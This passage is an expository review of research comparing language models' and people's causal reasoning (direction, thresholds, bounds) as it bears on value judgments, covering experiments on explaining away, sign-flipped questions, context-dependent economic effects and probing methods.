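# Do large language models share the intuitive causal models behind human value judgments?

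## Intuitive causal models and why value judgments need them

An intuitive theory is an informal, usually incomplete understanding, formed without instruction, of why things happen in some area of life. Most adults have one about how objects move and fall, another about what other people want and believe, and many smaller ones about illness, money or houseplants. An intuitive causal model is the part of such a theory that covers what causes what, in which direction and within what limits. People use these models when they judge that something is good, harmful, blameworthy or enough. Someone who says a neighbour neglected a dog, or a parent gave a child too much medicine, is making many assumptions about what food and medicine do, usually without stating them.

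Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. That text contains many value judgments but often leaves out the causal assumptions behind them. Whether the models end up with the same assumptions as people is an empirical question. It matters in practice because a system without them could misread the unstated limits in what people ask for.

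### What an intuitive theory is

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes several features that recur in what researchers call intuitive theories. Each theory covers a particular domain, which may be as broad as physics or as narrow as stacking objects. It almost always concerns causes, such as how a push makes an object move or how a desire can give rise to a belief. It must also be coherent. A list of facts about dogs, such as that they chase squirrels, lick faces and chew bones, becomes closer to a theory when these behaviors are explained by dogs' history as predators descended from wolves that have long lived with people.

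People's intuitive theories have large gaps that they tend not to notice. People can explain what every part of a stapler does while looking at one, but once it is out of sight, they almost always leave out some critical component. Part of what felt like knowledge was information they were getting from looking at the stapler.

Intuitive causal models can also distort people's predictions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that many people, including physics students, expect a ball that leaves a curved enclosure to keep curving, when it actually goes straight. People also often assume that an exponential process is linear. Suppose a patch of mould covers one square centimetre today and two tomorrow. Someone who expects it to grow by one square centimetre a day will predict ten square centimetres nine days from now, but if it doubles daily, it will cover 512. Someone who assumes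 linear growth may therefore think a tenant who waits nine days to act is patient, while someone who expects the mould to double daily would think the same tenant careless.

Such errors can persist after expert training. Professional astronomers take longer to verify statements about orbits when the science conflicts with the everyday picture of the sky turning around the earth. People also hold different theories, so "what people think" is not a completely fixed standard. In North America, nurses and college undergraduates tend to keep psychological and biological causes apart when they explain disease, while energy healers mix them freely.

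In *Intuitive theories*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2017) model an intuitive theory as a probabilistic program that generates possible courses of events. To decide whether one ball knocked another through a gate, a person can imagine the same scene without the first ball. If the second ball would have missed, the first one caused it to go through. They model the understanding of other minds similarly. An observer assumes that an agent plans sensibly, and infers from the agent's actions what it must have believed, wanted and been able to do.

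### How causes enter a verdict

Moral judgments use both kinds of inference. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, reviewed the main psychological accounts and found that they share a starting point, in which people identify a bad event and an agent who had some part in causing it. People then consider whether the agent meant it, and what the agent wanted and foresaw. One experiment in the review, by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, varied these factors separately. A woman in a sculpture class welds a piece of metal, and versions of the story differ in whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought she would, and whether she did. Judgments of how wrong her act was depended on her wishes and beliefs and hardly on the outcome, while blame depended on the outcome as well. In another experiment, people blamed an agent more when the agent caused a harm than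 when someone else caused the same harm.

Some distinctions that look purely moral depend on causal ones. People generally judge killing to be worse than letting die. Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that whether someone acts or fails to act affects moral judgment mainly by changing how far people see that person as the cause of what happened.

Some psychologists, whose view Guglielmo also covers, think the order can reverse. A person first feels that an outcome or an agent is bad, and that feeling then shapes their judgment of who caused what. If these psychologists are right, a causal judgment is not always a neutral input to a moral one.

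### Direction, threshold and bound

Much of what such verdicts assume about the world comes down to three relations between a cause x and an effect y.

A directional relation fixes which of the two is the cause, and whether raising it raises or lowers the effect. It is the sign of the change in y when x goes up and everything else stays put:

sign(Δy) when Δx > 0, which may be +, − or 0.

The roles do not swap. Rain wets the pavement, but hosing down the pavement brings no rain.

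A threshold relation is an effect that appears, or a word that applies, only once a quantity passes some level θ:

y = 1 if x ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

A bounded relation has an end point or a ceiling, or a benefit that peaks and then falls. A glass holds only so much and a journey ends on arrival, so y ≤ B for some limit B. In the peaked case, y rises with x until x\* and then falls, so the directional relation changes sign and "more is better" holds only below x\*.

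Artificial intelligence researchers developed formal versions of similar ideas decades ago. Forbus (1996), in *Qualitative Reasoning*, surveyed a field that started from the observation that people draw useful conclusions about the physical world without differential equations. One notation in the survey represents only that one quantity depends on another and increases with it. The causation runs in one direction, and other influences are allowed. The nearest equivalent to a threshold is the "limit point". To reason about a kettle, it is often enough to know how the water's temperature compares with its freezing and boiling points, because these determine which processes occur. A limit point can move, as the boiling point does with pressure.

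The formulas are more precise than the thoughts they represent. Few people could put a number on θ or x\*, and two people who agree that a plant needs "enough" water may disagree about how much is enough. The formulas also don't capture how fast an effect grows, which is the source of the error in the mould example. A person can know that mould spreads and still make an estimate that is off by a factor of fifty.

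Direction, threshold and bound are a convenient way to sort the evidence, but no established taxonomy in psychology or linguistics groups them together. Some tests cover a single relation, such as QuaRTz, described in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (2025). It has 3,864 questions about direction, such as whether air quality goes up or down when a city emits more pollutants. No benchmark appears to test all three relations against people's answers.

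### Keeping the plants watered

Suppose someone goes away for three weeks and asks a neighbour to water the plants. The plants die, and the owner says, "You looked after them badly." Whether this criticism is fair depends on what the neighbour did and on three assumptions about water.

| Assumption | Relation | What the neighbour did | If the assumption were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water prevents wilting | Direction: more water, less wilting | Never watered | The plants died of something else, and the neglect did no harm |
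| A few drops are not enough | Threshold: the plant recovers only if water ≥ θ | Gave each pot a few drops a day | The neighbour gave the plants what they needed |
| A pot that stays soaked kills the plant | Bound: benefit peaks at x\*, then falls | Flooded the pots every day | The neighbour was unusually conscientious |

Real plant care supports all three assumptions, but the threshold and the bound apply to different quantities. University of Maryland Extension's *Houseplant dieback* advises watering until water comes out of the bottom of the pot, then pouring off any that collects in the saucer. Iowa State University Extension's *Diagnosing Houseplant Problems Related to Poor Culture* recommends wetting the root ball thoroughly, then letting it dry before watering again. Each watering should be large, but the roots should spend little time in wet soil, so "give it plenty" and "don't overwater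 it" are both good advice. The right schedule also depends on the pot, potting mix, humidity and temperature, so no single value of θ would suit every plant.

Excess water reduces the oxygen in the soil, which damages a plant's fine roots and can kill it. The damaged roots can no longer take up water, so the plant wilts as it would in a drought. Iowa State University Extension warns that the wilting prompts owners to water even more. Somebody who knew only the directional relation would keep watering, because they could only interpret wilting as a sign of too little water. Somebody who also knew that there is a bound on how much water helps could avoid this mistake by feeling whether the soil was already wet.

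Nothing so far singles out the neighbour, since the plants would also have lived if a passing stranger had watered them properly. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, start from a similar case, in which Mary agrees to water Sam's plant but doesn't, and it dies. The plant would also have lived if George Bush had watered it, yet nobody calls his failure to do so a cause. They explain this by proposing that people pick out the omissions that violate a norm. In one of their experiments, a machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate put oil in it. When the job was Janet's alone, 21% of 28 participants agreed that Kate's omission caused the breakdown. When Kate was the backup, 92% of 37 did, although the machine needed the same oil in both versions. People's causal judgments evidently depend on expectations about conduct as well as physical facts, so a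 language model could get the botany right and still disagree with most people about who caused the plant's death.

### Agreement, correctness and use

Three questions about a language model are easy to confuse: whether it agrees with people, whether it is correct, and whether it uses the information it encodes.

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 50 language models with people's on 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers, covering physical and causal reasoning, moral judgment and other topics. Its main measure was R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect fit. The best model reached 0.59 on the text experiments. The human benchmark for text was 0.93, calculated by comparing random halves of the participants with each other and correcting for the smaller samples. The gap is wide, but the study reports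 its results by topic, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from direction, thresholds or bounds.

R² is also unaffected by a constant shift, so a model that gave everyone twenty points more blame than people do would still score 1, as would a model that placed every threshold too high by the same amount. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between the full distribution of human answers and the distribution a model predicts, where 0 is a perfect match. The best text score was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between halves of the human sample.

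Many value-laden questions have no answer key, so answers to them can't be marked correct or incorrect. In MoCa's *Causal Stories*, a set of short stories with human answers for comparison, plants dry up in the beds where two gardeners have each applied a different chemical. In one version, Alex deliberately misleads the other gardener, Benni, about which product to use, and 76% of 25 people say that Alex caused the plant to dry out. In a companion story, Benni applies the wrong chemical by accident. Asked whether Benni's fertilizing was the cause, people split 52% to 48%, a majority of one among 25 people, and MoCa labels the case ambiguous. A model can match or miss that split, but no fact about the chemicals would make "yes" the right answer.

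Where a correct answer exists, a model can disagree with people because it is right. For example, a model that predicts the ball will travel straight after leaving the curved enclosure is correct but disagrees with the many people who expect its path to bend. Wu and colleagues argue that models' low agreement scores are not simply the result of reasoning better than people. Only 11 of their experiments had accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gemini also tended to resemble people more on experiments where its accuracy compared better with theirs. The argument is fair for that material, but Wu and colleagues had chosen experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible. Their results therefore provide little evidence about areas where intuitive theories distort people's judgments, which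 is where being correct should lower a model's agreement with people.

A model can answer correctly without using the causal relation in question. *Caliper* (2026) tested five models on CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning questions, using both familiar variables and nonsense words. On the nonsense version, two small models mostly gave the same answer, while the other three varied their answers but scored near chance. Much of the models' performance had therefore depended on familiar words. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes that people, too, may match patterns in everyday reasoning. Conversely, a model may encode the fact that a pot is already soaked but still recommend more water.

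### Minimal pairs, probes and activation patching

Three methods help to tell these possibilities apart. The first is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one small edit that should change the answer. For the plants, both prompts could ask whether to water today, but one would describe the soil two inches down as dry and the other as damp. A model that always recommends watering would still get one of the two right. The two versions of the oil story use the same design with people. However, the edited word may itself be a cue to the answer. If "damp" often appears near "wait" in ordinary text, a model could pass without any idea of a bound, so researchers need many pairs with varied wording.

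As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from that list, such as whether the soil in the prompt is wet. They record the activity h for many prompts with known answers, fit weights w and a constant c so that w·h + c is positive for wet soil and negative for dry, and then test the probe on new prompts. If the probe does well, the activity contains the information in a form that is easy to read, but that alone is no evidence that the model's answer depends on it.

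Activation patching tests whether a model's answer depends on the activity at a particular place in the network. Researchers run the model on both halves of a minimal pair, copy the activity at that place from the dry-soil run into the damp-soil run, and see whether the output changes from "wait" to "water it". If it does, the activity there influences the answer. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information, since another part of the network may carry a second copy. In a related technique, steering, researchers modify the activity directly instead of copying it from another run. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines steering with probes to study human values. The probes detect traces of a value in a model's activity, and steering shows whether changing the model's representation of that value also changes its behaviour.

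## Direction: what causes what, and whether more means more or less

Psychologists have long studied how people reason from causes to effects and from effects to causes, so researchers can compare a model's answers on these questions with people's answers. Tests of whether more of a cause brings more or less of its effect come mostly from artificial intelligence research, where researchers usually score models against an answer key and use people mainly to confirm that the key makes sense.

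### Two possible causes of one effect

Suppose the owner of the houseplants comes home to a wilted fern. The neighbour may have forgotten to water it, or pests may have eaten its roots. Either could have done it alone, and neither makes the other more likely. Researchers call this structure a collider, because two causal arrows meet at the same effect:

C1 → E ← C2

Let C1 stand for the neighbour forgetting, C2 for the pests and E for the wilting, each equal to 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

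Predictive inference runs from causes to effect. The fern is least likely to wilt if neither cause is present and most likely if both are. Diagnostic inference runs from the wilting back to its causes. Seeing the fern wilted makes it more likely that the neighbour forgot. If the owner then finds pests, that should become less likely again, because the pests are enough to account for the wilting. Psychologists call this drop explaining away. Someone who knew only that forgetting, pests and wilting tend to occur together would instead suspect the neighbour more after finding pests. Explaining away is therefore a useful test of whether someone is using the direction of the arrows.

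A collider also requires the causes to be independent, so before anyone has looked at the fern, news of pests should not change the owner's opinion of the neighbour.

The noisy-OR formula puts numbers on this:

P(E=1) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

Here m1 and m2 are the strengths of the two causes, meaning the chance that each produces the effect when present. The leak, b, is the chance that an unmentioned cause, such as a cold draught, produces the effect. The chance of wilting is 1 minus the product of the chances that each possible cause fails to wilt the fern. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, so its bracket equals 1 and doesn't change the product.

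Take b = 0.1 and m1 = m2 = 0.8, and let each cause have a 0.5 chance of being present. The fern then wilts with probability 0.1 if neither cause is present, 0.82 if one is, and 0.964 if both are. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the neighbour forgot, first without pests and then with them:

P(C1=1 given E=1, C2=0) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

P(C1=1 given E=1, C2=1) = (0.5 × 0.964) / (0.5 × 0.964 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 0.54

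The difference, 0.35, is the size of the explaining-away effect. An owner who hasn't checked for pests should give a probability in between, 0.66. If the fern is healthy, the probability that the neighbour forgot is 0.17 with or without pests, because there is no wilting for the pests to explain.

### People and models on the same questions

Most of the human data on this come from an experiment that Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published in 2017, with 48 undergraduates at New York University. The students learned how a simplified society, economy or weather system works. In one version, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The students then answered 11 questions on a slider from 0 to 100, such as how likely low interest in religion is when urbanization and mobility are both low. Rehder and Waldmann wanted the answers to depend on the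 stated causes, so they chose topics the students knew little about, and told some students that urbanization raises mobility and others that it lowers it. They didn't say how strong the causes were or how common each condition was, so no single number is correct, although some patterns of answers are.

The students' predictions rose with the number of causes, as they should. But the students explained away only weakly, and they violated independence by judging one cause to be more likely when the other was present.

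Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* Rank correlations with the students' answers were 0.63 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini. All four models passed the predictive questions. On the diagnostic questions, GPT-4o and Claude explained away more than the students did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini wrongly treated one cause as evidence for the other. GPT-3.5 and Gemini also violated independence more than the students did. Claude's answers came closest to independence, and GPT-4o's erred slightly in the opposite direction, as if one cause made the other less likely.

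The language models also seemed to use what they had learned about economies, societies and weather. Nothing in the stories made one cause stronger than the other. But when Dettki and colleagues fitted a causal model to each set of answers, the strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 for every language model, on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.12 for the average student.

Newer models look less like people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with the same students. The students' explaining away came to about 0.1, while most of the models explained away much more and treated the causes as independent. In a related workshop paper, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more than people did. Eight violated independence when they answered without reasoning first.

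The best models nevertheless reached a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students. A rank correlation measures only how closely a model's ordering of the 11 questions, from least to most likely, matches people's, so a model can score well and still explain away several times as strongly as people do.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder also tested how much these results depended on the content of the stories. They replaced the names of the variables with random ten-character strings, such as "u8jzPde0Ig". In other versions they inserted irrelevant text, either placeholder Latin or a sentence from a different story. They asked for every answer both directly and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before giving a number.

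Dettki's (2025) master's thesis on the same tasks, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, describes the models' reasoning as robust to meaningless names (random strings) but not to irrelevant text. With irrelevant text, many models explained away less and violated independence more often, though still less than people do. Chain of thought reversed much of this decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed across all eight combinations of conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was erratic when it answered directly and much steadier with chain of thought, which raised its rank correlation with people by 0.50, to 0.845. However, chain of thought slightly reduced explaining away in some models that already did it well, including GPT-4o. Nobody tested people on the versions with irrelevant text or meaningless names, which they might have found harder than the models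 did.

### Better reasoning or a missing assumption

Some of the difference between the models and undergraduates could come from the leak rather than from the models being better at this. The table shows three ways to reason about the fern, all of which use a 0.5 chance for each cause and follow the rules of probability exactly.

| What the reasoner assumes | Leak b | Strengths m1 and m2 | Neighbour forgot, if there are no pests | Neighbour forgot, if there are pests | Explaining away |
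|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stated causes are the whole story | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The stated causes are most of the story | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Much else could be going on | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The bottom row has about as much explaining away as the students showed, but it involves no reasoning mistake. Someone who believes that ferns often wilt for reasons nobody has mentioned should learn little about the neighbour from finding pests.

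The values Dettki fitted to the answers follow this pattern. Models that explained away strongly and did not violate independence had leaks between 0 and 0.1 and strengths between 0.75 and 0.99. Models that explained away weakly or violated independence had leaks between 0.15 and 0.62 and strengths between 0.25 and 0.82. In the 2026 comparison, Dettki and colleagues subtracted the leak from the average strength to score how closely each model or person stuck to the stated causes. The three rows of the table would score 1, 0.7 and 0.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, and most models scored higher than people.

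A low leak is appropriate for a logic puzzle, where the stated causes are the only ones, but usually wrong for houseplants and societies. The instructions did not specify whether to ignore other causes, so the students may have imagined a real society while the models treated the question as a puzzle. Dettki and her colleagues acknowledge this, and a follow-up could test it by telling both groups that nothing else can produce the effect. If people's explaining away then rose to the models' level, the models would have been missing only a human assumption about the task.

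The assumption would affect how a model judges people. The three reasoners in the table hardly differ once the owner has found pests. But when the owner has looked for pests and found none, the first is certain that the neighbour forgot, while the last thinks it only somewhat more likely than not. A model that took every list of possible causes to be complete would accuse people too readily whenever it had ruled out the alternatives it knew about. This is a prediction from the formula, and the experiments did not test judgments of blame.

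The students' slider started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle and weakened their explaining away, but this can't be the main reason it was weak. Their average answers spanned 66 points of the 100-point scale, and stretching them to cover all of it would raise their explaining away only from 0.1 to about 0.15.

People may also consider too few possibilities. In a psychological model called the mutation sampler, a person starts by imagining a world with everything present or everything absent, then changes it step by step. After only a few steps, the causes still occur together in too many of the imagined cases. This model fitted the students' answers slightly better than ordinary causal reasoning did, with an average of 3.7 steps. It also improved the fit for three of the four language models in the earlier comparison, but not for GPT-4o.

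The mutation sampler also accounts for independence violations. A leak cannot, because the formula leaves the two causes independent until someone observes the effect, whatever values b, m1 and m2 take. The students' violations would be defensible only if they had imagined some link between the causes, perhaps that urban societies tend to be less religious. That is a sensible belief about real societies, but Rehder and Waldmann reversed the directions for some students and found no significant difference in their answers. The violations therefore look more like an error, and the models that avoid them are probably reasoning better on that point.

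### Chains and common causes

People's judgments also seem to depend on where a cause sits in a longer story. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared three structures that share the same link from C to B:

- a chain, A → C → B
- a common cause, A ← C → B
- a control with no A, C → B

In the chain version of one story, making sex work illegal (A) increases the profits of organized crime (C), which can in turn lead to more gender-based crime (B). The question in every version was how likely C is to lead to B. Once C has happened, A should make no difference, so all three versions should get the same answer.

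About 320 people in the United States and Britain rated the link roughly 7 points higher in the chain than in the control, and 9 points higher than in the common cause, on a 100-point scale. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle of a chain as a mechanism, and trust mechanisms more than associations. Both differences were statistically significant, but the Bayes factors were 0.86 and 0.71. Because these are below 1, the data fit "no difference" slightly better than a difference, so the evidence for the human bias is not very strong.

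The researchers then gave the same stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Luminous, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. The models' average ratings were 67.6 for chains, 64.9 for common causes and 55.1 for controls. Like people, the models rated chains highest, and Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that they have a similar bias, which they may have picked up from the way people write about causes. But people rated common causes and controls about the same, while the models rated common causes nearly 10 points higher. Most of the increase over controls came from mentioning a third event, regardless of the direction of its causal link.

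How closely the models matched people also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 did not distinguish between chains and common causes. The models resembled people most at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9, where the researchers drew 100 random answers to each question. Random variation in one model's answers differs from disagreement among people, so this is weak evidence that the models and people share an assumption about chains.

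### Causal structure or familiar wording

A model might get the direction right because it has worked out the causal structure, or because certain words usually go with "yes". *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built to distinguish these two cases. For example, umbrella sales and traffic jams both increase in the monsoon season, but neither causes the other. The correct answer is therefore "no" when the question is whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, but "yes" when it is whether the monsoon season will cause both to increase.

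Wang and colleagues trained models on one question from each such pair and tested them on the other. A model that had only learned to say "no" to anything about umbrellas and monsoons would get the test question wrong. To prevent models from relying on the sentence pattern instead, the benchmark has an equal number of pairs with the opposite structure. For instance, typing practice increases typing speed, and the week of the city budget affects neither.

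Models trained only on answers did poorly, and training on written reasoning steps helped. The researchers then placed irrelevant text before the reasoning. This hurt models that wrote out their steps more than models that had to reason internally because the researchers had gradually removed the written steps during training. In the collider experiments, chain of thought protected models from irrelevant text. The results may differ because the irrelevant text in those experiments was in the question, where a model can discard it while reasoning, but here it was at the start of the reasoning itself.

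CausalFlip's training questions are designed to reward a misleading association, so a low score could mean that a model stopped using causal knowledge it already had. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of different kinds of training than about models' causal beliefs. The test also has no human comparison, and people who had just practiced on similar questions might make some of the same mistakes.

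### More and less

Once it is clear what the cause is, there remains the question of whether more of it means more or less of the effect. Two datasets from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle turned the older work on qualitative reasoning into tests of ordinary language. Tafjord, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *QUAREL*, wrote q+ for a relation in which two quantities rise together and q− for one in which the second falls as the first rises. One of their 2,771 questions concerns a toy car that rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and asks which surface has more resistance. The reasoning takes three steps:

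1. The car's distance is greater on wood than on carpet.
2. Friction and distance have a q− relation.
3. Friction must therefore be greater on the carpet.

In a longer chain of causes, multiplying the signs of the links gives the overall direction. Smoothness reduces friction and friction reduces speed, so smoothness increases speed, because two negatives make a positive. The signs alone can't determine the direction when a cause works through two routes with opposite signs. For example, exercise burns energy but also increases appetite, so someone who takes it up may or may not lose weight.

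The questions are easy for people, and one person got 96.4% of a sample right. They were hard for the software of the time because changing "more" to "less" reverses the answer while leaving almost every other word in place. *QUARTZ* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) tested this systematically. Online workers wrote questions based on 400 general statements, such as that more rain makes surfaces damper. Other workers then flipped each question, so that one about more rain became one about less. The workers who wrote the original questions had reversed the direction of the statement only about 10% of the time, which gives a model an easy shortcut, since it can assume the direction stays the same.

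The flipped questions exposed that shortcut. A version of BERT, an early language model from Google, that was trained on general science questions got 76.0% of the unflipped questions right but only 33.2% of the flipped ones. Guessing would have got 50%, so the model was usually giving the answer that would have been right before the flip. Training on equal numbers of both kinds closed most of the gap. The best system then got 77.3% of the unflipped questions and 70.2% of the flipped ones right. Its overall score of 73.7% was still well below the 95.0% that people averaged when they could see the relevant statement.

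Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* tests Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on naming the quantities in 81 of the general statements behind QuaRTz and giving each quantity's sign, meaning whether it goes up or down. Phi-4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for finding the quantities and had the right sign for 95.2% of those it found. A rule-based program scored only 16.1 for finding quantities but had the right sign for 90.0% of those it found, so signs seem to be easier to get right than quantities. One of Phi-4's supposed mistakes is debatable. The sentence said that convection on the early earth was faster "and so plate tectonics was faster", and Phi-4 named convection as the cause. The answer key lists the age of the earth as the cause, but many human readers would agree with Phi-4.

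This test has two limits. QuaRTz has been on the web since 2019, so Phi-4 may have seen it in training. The statements also give the direction, so a model that correctly applies "more pollutants mean poorer air quality" may be unable to supply that relationship when it isn't stated. People making value judgments usually have to supply the direction themselves.

### When context reverses the sign

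Whether a cause raises or lowers an outcome can depend on the circumstances. Economists have found that raising the minimum wage can increase employment in some settings and reduce it in others, depending on regulation, enforcement and the state of the market. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) collects 10,490 findings from 2,595 economics and finance papers, each with a description of where and when it applied. An October 2026 revision of the paper tests 19 models on these findings. A model reads the setting, the cause and the outcome, and predicts whether the study reported a positive, negative, mixed or no significant effect.

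The best models did this well. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.9% of the economics questions right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.1% of the finance questions right. The descriptions did not include the results, so the models had to predict them. A simple word-counting method scored about 47%, so the wording of the questions only partly reveals the answers.

In a harder version, the model also gets the result of a related study from a different setting. For example, it might be given the effect of a higher subsidy on insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then predict the effect of a higher subsidy in an American insurance exchange. The two studies reported the same kind of effect in 291 of the 415 pairs and did not in the other 124. Lee and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on the second study, which they call the target, with and without the first study's result.

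| Did the two studies agree? | Target study alone | With an unrelated finding | With the related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| No (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

An unrelated finding lowered the models' accuracy by about 4 points in either case, presumably as a distraction. The related finding raised accuracy when it pointed the right way and lowered it when it didn't, so the models were relying on it. Some reliance is reasonable, since copying the first study's sign would have been right 70% of the time, but most models were poor at recognizing the exceptions. The losses cancelled out the gains, so their overall accuracy was almost the same with the related finding (74.8%) as without it (75.1%).

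Accuracy varied widely between models. Where the studies disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80.6% right, compared with 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 13.7% for the small open model Qwen3 8B. A language model can evidently identify when a context reverses an effect, though most of the 19 did so badly.

More reasoning did not reliably help. In another test, Lee and colleagues secretly replaced the first study's sign with a false one. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, or turned on extended thinking in Claude Haiku, accuracy fell by an average of 9.7 points, and the models became more likely to repeat the false sign. The extra reasoning may have given them more ways to justify the result they were shown.

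Human experts found these questions hard too. Three economists each answered ten questions per task. On the pairs that disagreed, they got 47.2% right, while the commercial models averaged 36.3% on the same questions. With false signs, the economists got 23.3%, compared with the models' 50.3%. They may have trusted the finding more because researchers don't expect an invented result in a summary of a published study. The sample is far too small to rank people against models, but it gives no reason to think that experts can reliably tell when an economic effect changes sign.

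The models were worst at predicting no effect. They got 77.6% of the positive effects right, 64.0% of the negative ones and 19.2% of those where the study found no significant effect. In the notation of the previous section, they rarely chose 0 for the sign of Δy. Part of the reason may be that a small study can miss a real effect, and a model can't tell from the setting when this has happened. Even so, assuming that every proposed cause has an effect would be a serious fault in a model that judges conduct, because it would find harm or benefit in actions that made no difference.

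The answer key also has weaknesses. Lee and colleagues used language models to extract the findings from the papers. Economists approved 86.6% of a sample of the entries that had passed the filters, so a perfect economist would probably not score 100%.

### A direction that a model encodes but does not report

A model can give the wrong answer about direction even when it has registered the right one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 CLadder questions in which the stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and required an immediate yes or no answer. The models got between 35% and 52.5% of the questions right, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

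Ding and Zhang also trained a probe on each model's internal activity, using only questions where the evidence agrees with common sense. They then applied it unchanged to the 80 questions where the evidence contradicts common sense. The probe recovered the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time in every model. It scored above 91% even at layers they had chosen in advance, and it beat a control probe trained on shuffled answers by 30 to 36 points. The activity evidently contains the stated direction, even when that direction is absurd.

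In their spoken answers, the models got about half of these questions right, which doesn't quite support Ding and Zhang's description of those answers as reverting to common sense. A model that always followed common sense would get every question wrong, as BERT tended to do on flipped questions. These models seem to have been influenced by both the evidence and their prior beliefs, or to have been guessing.

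It is less certain that the models use the information that the probe reads. In one experiment, researchers erased a single direction in the activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Swapping cause and effect in a question had changed the model's output. Erasing the direction removed 96% of that change, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the erased direction, but it comes from 30 pairs of common-sense questions, which are not the kind that models have trouble with.

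Adjusting the activity along the same direction hardly affected the answers to the contrary questions. Ding and Zhang then tried activation patching on the 42 questions the model had got wrong. They replaced its entire activity at layer 27 with activity from a matching common-sense question, and this corrected 57% of the answers. But layer 27 is almost the last in that model, so the patch may simply have carried over an answer the model had already computed for the other question.

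## Thresholds: how much counts as enough

The neighbour may know that water prevents wilting and still not know how much to pour, because that depends on a threshold. Some thresholds are facts about the world that experiments can find, such as the dose below which a poison has no effect. Others depend on how people use words, such as how strong someone must be before people call them "strong".

Many value words depend on both causal facts and a threshold. Whether a dose is "safe" depends on what it does to the body and on how much risk the speaker will accept. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even when a speaker clearly means emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a particular case is bad enough to count. A model could therefore get all the toxicology right and still misinterpret what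 someone means by "safe".

### A hidden number in "strong"

Linguists call words such as "strong", "tall" and "hot" gradable adjectives, because they come in degrees. In one common theory, each contains a hidden threshold:

"x is strong" is true if strength(x) > θ

The speaker doesn't say what θ is, so the listener has to infer it from context. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example "Malik is quite tall". A speaker comparing Malik with other five-year-old boys has a much lower threshold in mind than one comparing him with adults.

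Listeners can rarely work out the threshold θ exactly. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) describes one way to handle this, in which a person either is tall or isn't, and a probability represents the listener's uncertainty about which side of the threshold the person is on.

Suppose strength runs from 1 to 10, and a listener thinks θ is equally likely to be any whole number in that range. Jack has a strength of 7. He counts as strong if θ is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, which is six of the ten possibilities:

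P(Jack is strong) = P(θ < 7) = 6/10 = 0.6

Negation reverses the condition, and a change of context moves the range of θ.

| Statement about Jack | Possible values of θ | True if | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is strong | 1 to 10 | θ < 7 | 0.6 |
| He is not strong | 1 to 10 | θ ≥ 7 | 0.4 |
| He is strong for a beginner | 1 to 5 | θ < 7 | 1.0 |
| He is strong for a professional | 6 to 10 | θ < 7 | 0.2 |

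Many players are neither strong nor weak, so "weak" needs its own threshold and applies to players whose strength falls below it. If that threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, a player with a strength of 3 is weak with probability 0.4 but "not strong" with probability 0.8.

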